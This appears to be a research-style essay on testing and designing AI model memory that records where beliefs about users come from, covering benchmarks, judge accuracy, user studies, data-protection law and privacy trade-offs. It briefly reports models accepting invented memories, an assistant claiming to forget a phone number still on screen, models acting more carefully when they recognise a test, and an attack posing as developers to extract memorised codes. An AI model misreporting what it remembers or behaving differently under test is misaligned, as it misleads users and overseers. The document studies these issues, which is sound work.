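A team could borrow the format of *CUE-Mem* (2026). Its questions with false premises offer "The history does not specify" as one of four options, and it records which real details make each false premise tempting. For the vegetarian example, those details would be the two recipe requests.

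A test needs to pair each misleading question with one whose premise is true. Otherwise, an assistant that always replied "you never told me that" would get full marks, even though it would give the same reply to users who had told it.

### Removing the evidence

An assistant may cite a message that supports a belief without having used it. To find out, a team can change the conversation, rerun it from the start, and see whether the belief and the explanation change as they should:

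| Change to the March messages | Expected belief | Expected explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Perhaps vegetarian | A guess from two requests |
| Remove the question about train times | Perhaps vegetarian | A guess from two requests |
| Remove the lasagne request | A weaker guess, or none | The curry request, if there is a guess |
| Remove both recipe requests | None | None |
| Add "for my sister" to both requests | None about the user's diet | None |
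| Add "I'm vegetarian" | Vegetarian | The user said so |

The team also has to remove the assistant's replies to a deleted message, because "here's your vegetarian lasagne" would reveal the request. It should run each version many times, since a model's output varies from run to run. If the belief appears in 18 of 20 runs with the requests and 4 of 20 without them (invented figures), the requests account for most of it, but something else is contributing, perhaps another message or a generalisation from the model's training.

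Where the team removes the evidence also matters. When *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026), a paper on training models to manage memory, removed the evidence from the original conversation, the answer was wrong for 98.7% of the questions. Deleting the matching memory entry changed the answer only 68% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the 98.7% figure covers only questions that a model had already got wrong without the evidence. The memory test also deleted one entry at a time, even when the answer had cited several. If one deletion has no effect, a team should remove all the cited entries together before concluding that the citation was false.

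Researchers can also test an explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when its input changes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a model's reasoning to a second model, which tries to predict the first model's answer to an altered question. If an assistant says it guessed the user's diet from two recipe requests, a reader should expect it not to make that guess without them, and if it still does, the explanation left something out.

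The fifth question calls for a different procedure, because the assistant must store the belief before its support disappears. The team lets the assistant store "the user is vegetarian" and suggest restaurants, then adds the remark about the sister. The team should check for what Wang and colleagues call under-invalidation, which here means keeping the diet or the restaurant suggestions, and over-invalidation, which here means deleting the record of the two requests or an unrelated dislike of mushrooms. Wang and colleagues put a similar-sounding but independent memory into every case, so a system that withdraws everything on the topic fails.

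The team should then run consolidation again and repeat the question, in case the assistant infers the same diet from the earlier requests.

### What the main benchmarks leave out

None of the four benchmarks that bear most closely on beliefs about users scores source attribution.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about details scattered through long chat histories. They test finding facts, combining them across conversations, reasoning about dates, handling updates and declining to answer when the information isn't there. In 2024, GPT-4o got 61% right from histories of about 115,000 tokens. *Agent Zero Memory* now reports 95.6% with GPT-5.5. The model makes a large difference, since the systems in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) scored no more than 67% with smaller models. Sophisticated memory may matter less, since He and colleagues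 got 90% with GPT-5.6 Luna just by searching the original conversations, and none of the 11 memory systems they tested scored above 84%.

A system could get full marks on LongMemEval with every source label wrong, because the benchmark scores only the answers. Its annotators marked where the evidence for each answer is, and Wu and colleagues use those marks to score how well a system finds that evidence. A team could reuse the marks to check citations, but would have to add its own labels for whether each belief was stated or inferred. Many of the facts about users come up indirectly, as when a request for help with car insurance reveals that the user has bought a car. The successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), tests what agents learn from using websites, so it is less relevant to beliefs about users.

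*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers preferences that users mostly imply. Its 1,000 invented users reveal their tastes through tasks such as polishing an email. GPT-5-Chat chose the reply that suited the user 45.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores have risen only modestly since. The best memory system in He and colleagues' comparison scored 50% when tested on a fifth of the questions, and a model given the full history scored 57% in the HabitusMem tests.

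One part of this benchmark resembles the sister example, because some messages express another person's preferences. Models handled these correctly only 17.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the user's own preferences. But the score depends on whether the reply fits the user, and the assistant never has to explain where its beliefs about the user came from.

STALE has 400 scenarios with three questions each. Besides the direct and misleading questions, it includes ordinary requests, such as one for a commuting plan, that a model can answer well only if it applies the new information. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall, the best of any model working alone, and Chao and colleagues' own memory system reached 68%. In the harder 200 scenarios, a change in one part of a user's life undermines a belief about another. *TRACE* (2026) has since reported 90% to 91% on 128 of these, using a Gemini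 model.

Even a perfect score on STALE would not settle the fifth question, because Chao and colleagues include a scenario only if the new information makes the old belief false, which the remark about the sister doesn't do.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures the overuse of memory with 1,700 test items. It penalises assistants for bringing up irrelevant personal details, repeating the same details, and agreeing with users too readily. GPT-4o mini averaged 83 out of 100 without memory and between 40 and 56 with it. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because an assistant with no memory can't bring up irrelevant memories.

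The most relevant part of OP-Bench is a set of 200 questions about things the user supposedly said or did that aren't in memory. GPT-4o mini scored 68 on these without memory and 22 to 27 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 without memory, so it often accepted invented memories even then. These questions test whether an assistant rejects a false memory, but not whether it can distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Hu and colleagues also tested only models that are now old.

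| Test | True or up to date? | Recorded source right? | Source reported? | Source accounts for belief? | Belief goes with its source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | Yes | No | No | No | Only when a new fact replaces it |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Yes | No | No | No | Only when a preference changes |
| STALE | Yes | No | No | No | Only when the belief becomes false |
| OP-Bench | Partly | No | Only by rejecting invented memories | No | No |
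| Ding and Wu | Yes | No | Yes, for who said it | No | Only when a new fact replaces it |
| Zhan and colleagues | No | Yes, for who said it | No | Partly, by changing the source | No |

The tests by Ding and Wu and by Zhan and colleagues score sources, but neither has a label for the assistant's own inferences from what the user wrote.

### Who marks the answers?

Most of these benchmarks use a language model to mark replies. Its marks can agree closely with people's, at over 97% for LongMemEval and 95.8% for STALE, but that may not be enough for measuring rare errors. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 97% of true "you told me" claims and 97% of false ones. If 17% of an assistant's claims are false, the judge will mark about 19% as false. If only 1% are false, it will mark about 4% as false, and most of the claims it marks as false will be true.

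Judges can also disagree completely when the marking rule is unclear. Lu and colleagues had two models mark the same ten memories from their gift tests, each about a different topic, such as jasmine tea. One model passed one memory and the other passed nine. All ten memories correctly recorded a gift for the user's sister. But the user had also expressed an interest in the item earlier, and the rule rejected any memory that presented the item as the user's own interest.

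A program can do much of the marking. Zhan and colleagues counted an action only if the assistant called the right tool with exactly the right details. For attribution, the assistant can fill in a source field, and the program can compare it with the script. People can then check a sample of the free-text replies, particularly those containing "you told me" or "you mentioned".

Scripted conversations also have weaknesses. GPT-5 both wrote and checked the material in PersonaMem-v2, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat graded the open-ended replies, including GPT-5-Chat's own. Ding and Wu avoided some of this overlap by using a Gemini model to answer questions about dialogues that GPT-5.4 had helped write. OP-Bench starts from simulated conversations between two friends and treats one friend as the assistant. Invented users also rarely misremember what they said, joke about their diet or share an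 account with a sister.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) draws on the anonymised activity of real people and traces each claim about them to several things they did. This gives the claims better support, but several actions can still share one misleading cause, such as cooking for a vegetarian sister. To learn whether the beliefs are true, a team has to ask the people themselves. A small group of volunteers who share their logs and check the assistant's beliefs about them would supplement the scripts well.

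A model may also be more careful when it recognises a test. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* includes a prompt that tells the model it is being tested and that its reasoning should mention everything that affects its answer. This can show how well a model is able to explain itself, but not how well it does so when a user just asks for a restaurant recommendation. Even asking "when did I tell you that?" gives the model a hint that the source is in doubt. In MirageBench, models made far fewer mistakes when asked directly what they could infer than when writing a letter or a dating profile.

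Some of the test should consist of ordinary requests that don't mention memory or sources. The team can count how often the assistant wrongly adds a phrase like "since you told me you're vegetarian" and compare that rate with the rate in the volunteers' everyday chats. If the assistant does much better on the test scripts, it may be recognising them as tests, or they may be easier than real conversation. Putting the volunteers' own messages into the test format would help distinguish these explanations.

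## What do users gain and lose when sources are recorded?

A record that passes all of these tests can still both help and harm the user it describes. A user who wonders why every restaurant suggestion is vegetarian can see that the assistant's belief came from two recipe requests, and explain that the food was for a sister. But anyone else who opens the account can see those requests too.

### Finding the cause of a mistake

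Monteiro and colleagues showed this kind of record to 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Their tool read up to 100 of each person's recent conversations, drew inferences about them, and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Participants rated 215 inferences. They had picked about half of these themselves, and the tool chose the rest for being sensitive. Participants considered 77% of the inferences accurate and were comfortable with most, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

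The linked messages helped participants see what had gone wrong. One had pasted a job description, and the tool had treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another objected that the tool had inferred a habit from a single request: "I only asked you one time." Participants also used the messages to decide whether to correct an inference or just restrict its use.

Every participant saw the evidence, so the study doesn't measure how much harder these decisions would have been without it. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT may not have drawn the same ones.

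A record doesn't help users who can't find it. In *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 15 people told a test assistant something and then imagined that they didn't want it to remember. Only three found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number and then asked what the number was. The assistant claimed not to remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant didn't believe the assistant.

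The same people also tried Fence, a system that keeps a conversation out of memory if it touches on a topic the user has chosen to protect. A banner in the chat names the topic. Twelve of the 15 found the assistant's memory easier to understand with Fence, though the reduction in mental effort was not statistically significant. Fence shows users why the assistant didn't store something, rather than where a stored belief came from, but the results suggest that explanations work better in the conversation than on a settings page.

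*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, a 2026 study of an AI companion, recommends that the memory view separate what users said from how the system interpreted it. By contrast, ChatGPT's default memory view is now a summary that doesn't show individual entries, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026).

Ideally, a user would have to correct a belief only once. Anthropic promises this in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, where fixing a company's old name in one file fixes it in every later conversation. Removing a detail from ChatGPT can take more work. OpenAI tells users to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps. If ChatGPT linked each belief to its sources, it could do much of this search itself.

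### Legal rights over sources and inferences

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data. They can also ask for any available information about its source, but only if the organisation didn't collect the data from them. European regulators count observing someone as collecting data from them, so this rule doesn't cover the recipe requests. It is less clear how the rule applies to inferences.

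| Belief | Whose data it is | Right to learn the source |
|---|---|---|
| "Asked for vegetarian recipes twice" | The user's | No, because the data came from the user |
| "The user is vegetarian" | The user's | Unclear, because the assistant inferred it from the user's requests |
| "The sister is vegetarian" | The sister's | Yes in principle, because the data came from somebody else |

The sister has the clearest right to know the source, but she probably doesn't know the belief exists. The right also covers only *available* information, so a company that never recorded the source may have little to tell her.

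Inferences generally count as personal data. The GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in Nowak (2017) that this can include opinions, such as an examiner's comments on an exam script. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on the right of access also list inferred data, including the results of personalisation. But in YS and others (2014), the court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, though the facts about the applicant were.

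The right to have inaccurate data corrected is harder to apply to a guess than to a fact. In its guidance on AI, the ICO advises organisations to label inferences as statistically informed guesses and to record their provenance, which is close to storing each belief with its source and confidence. However, the label could also work against the user. If the user eats meat, "the user is vegetarian" is inaccurate, but "the assistant guessed on 10 March that the user was vegetarian" remains true, so a company could argue that it has nothing to correct.

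In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law gives people too little control over what organisations conclude about them. They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or could damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. An organisation would have to justify three things in advance:

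- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable.

People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable. A guess about diet that affects only restaurant suggestions would probably not be risky enough to qualify for a challenge. A guess that someone is pregnant would be much more likely to qualify if it affected a job application.

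Some legal scholars doubt that individual rights can solve such problems. Daniel Solove argues in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023) that people can't manage their privacy across the huge number of organisations that hold their data. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal partly avoids this objection, because organisations would have to justify an inference before anyone complained. In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), Alicia Solow-Niederman points out that organisations can use data about many people to infer things about someone else. An assistant does this when it guesses a user's diet from what it has learned about other people who ask for vegetarian recipes, and the user has no control over that data.

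The EU has not adopted a general right to reasonable inferences. But in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. This applies only to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

California's privacy law explicitly includes inferences used to build a profile of a consumer. In March 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences even if a business generated them itself from public information. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as its algorithm. The opinion is influential but doesn't bind the courts. The law also has gaps:

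- It entitles people to know the categories of sources, so "your conversations" might be a sufficient answer.
- It lets people correct inaccurate information, but they can delete only information that a business collected from them, which may exclude inferences.

California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, so they wouldn't cover restaurant suggestions. In the EU, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 that information should count as personal data only for organisations with a realistic way of identifying the person. An assistant's developer can usually identify its account holders, so this change would matter more for the sister than for the user.

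### What a source trail exposes

The GDPR also requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, which is an argument against detailed records. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured one risk of keeping users' original words in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They hid invented codes in long chat histories and tried to get a model to reveal them, for example by asking directly or posing as developers. With Gemma 3 12B, they recovered 73% of the codes on average when the memory held the original messages, and 29% when it held only the key facts. The model answered 57% of ordinary questions correctly from the original messages and nearly as many, 52%, from the key facts.

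This risk is smaller if the assistant keeps the evidence somewhere the model doesn't normally read, but that doesn't protect users from other people with access to the account. Suppose an assistant suspects that a user is pregnant because they asked about morning sickness and folic acid. A partner might not find those questions among hundreds of chats, but a record headed "may be pregnant" would list them together. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study about disclosing a disability to AI, said the only thing they wanted to control was "who can access my ChatGPT account".

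An assistant can also share its beliefs about a user with other services. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use a dietary preference to write a web search. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated their comfort with the AI platform using an inference at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. An assistant may need to tell a restaurant-booking tool that a customer doesn't eat meat, but it doesn't need to share the conversations it inferred this from.

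An assistant can keep a memory after the user deletes the chats it came from, and can recreate a deleted memory if those chats remain. After a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested deletion on 50 chat histories. When they deleted codes from the original messages but not from the key facts extracted from those messages, they could still recover about 20% of the codes, about as many as when they deleted nothing. Recovery fell to zero when they rewrote the key facts from the cleaned messages, removed the key facts, or blacked out the code. A distinctive code is easy to find, but it would be harder to remove every sentence that implies a user is vegetarian.

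Source links can make deletion more precise. The system in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) records which parts of its memory came from each exchange. In one example, a user describes three bikes and later mentions buying a fourth. If the user asks the assistant to forget the update, the system can find the memory from that exchange and exclude it without changing the earlier description.

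### When to mention the source

An assistant that explains the source of every belief would soon become tiresome. Microsoft had a similar problem with unrequested help in the 1990s. *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents* (Jameson, 2003) describes a prototype called Lumière, which offered help only when the estimated chance that the user needed it passed a threshold that users could adjust. The Office Assistant that Microsoft released used simpler rules that didn't account for whether a user was willing to be interrupted, and its pop-ups became known as distracting.

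People also differ in how much they want to hear about an assistant's memory. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) interviewed users of AI companions. One described a character repeating a familiar gesture without mentioning the earlier occasion. Another wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and a third wanted to be able to mark memories as outdated or incorrect.

"I inferred this about you" can also be unsettling, especially if the user didn't expect the inference. Monteiro and colleagues found a large difference between inferences that were only intrusive and those that were also surprising:

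| Participants' view of the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Neither | 82 | 4.82 |

Fifteen of the 18 participants were concerned about how the system could have known something. Showing them the source would explain how it knew, but might not make the inference feel less intrusive.

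An assistant that doesn't tell users what it remembers about them may only delay their surprise. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*, and most reacted negatively when they learned what ChatGPT remembered about them. Saying nothing also keeps users from correcting the assistant's guesses.

For an ordinary topic like diet, the assistant could describe what the user did rather than what it inferred about them: "You've asked for vegetarian recipes, so I've included some vegetarian places." This gives the user a chance to mention the sister and probably sounds less like profiling than "I inferred that you're vegetarian." For a possible pregnancy, the assistant should explain its reasoning only if the user asks, because someone else might see the screen.

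### Designs that reduce the costs

| Design | What it reduces | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers to messages instead of copies | The number of copies of private text | The full explanation, if the user deletes the messages |
| Storage on the user's device | The company's access to the records | Easy use across devices |
| Attribution on request | Interruptions and awkward remarks | The chance to catch mistakes the user never asks about |
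| Not storing sensitive inferences | The harm if somebody else reads the memory | Some useful personalisation |

Pointers seem to offer the best trade-off. When a user deletes the lasagne chat, the assistant can use the pointers to find which beliefs to recheck. It can no longer show the user the original words, nor should it be able to after a deletion. The pointers may still reveal that a conversation took place on 3 March, so the assistant should eventually remove them too.

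Storing beliefs on the user's device protects privacy less than it appears to if the model runs on the company's servers, because the device still has to send the relevant beliefs with each request. Running the model locally avoids this but usually means using a smaller one. Users may also expect less of a local model. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), participants expected chatbots that process everything locally to be less helpful for emotional support. The study didn't test whether the support would be worse.

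Attribution on request suits people who don't want more settings to manage. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* thought that controls over what an assistant shares between sessions would "probably be overwhelming", but still wanted a way to make it forget personal health symptoms. But a user who sees a plausible list of restaurants may never think to ask why they are all vegetarian. A small "Why these?" link beside the list would make the question easier to ask without adding anything to the reply.

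Companies handle sensitive information differently. Anthropic has Claude leave topics such as health, religion and politics out of memory unless the user opts in. If the user does, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something on one of these topics. It never saves some details, such as immigration status and criminal history. *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that OpenAI had told Axios it steered ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to. OpenAI warns on its current help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

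Leaving out health information can deprive users of useful advice. Axios reports that Christina Wadsworth Kaplan of OpenAI asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four, but ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

Filters also make mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested models on 1,300 messages that three people had sorted into 15 sensitive categories. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94% of the labels the people assigned, but about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. A larger share would probably be wrong in everyday chats, where sensitive messages are rarer than in the test. After a false alarm, Fence excludes the whole conversation, which one participant called "not ideal" for chats that run for months.

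Even a perfect filter wouldn't cover inferences that the assistant makes only while writing a reply. For example, the assistant might search the user's chats, find some about morning sickness, and conclude that the user is pregnant.
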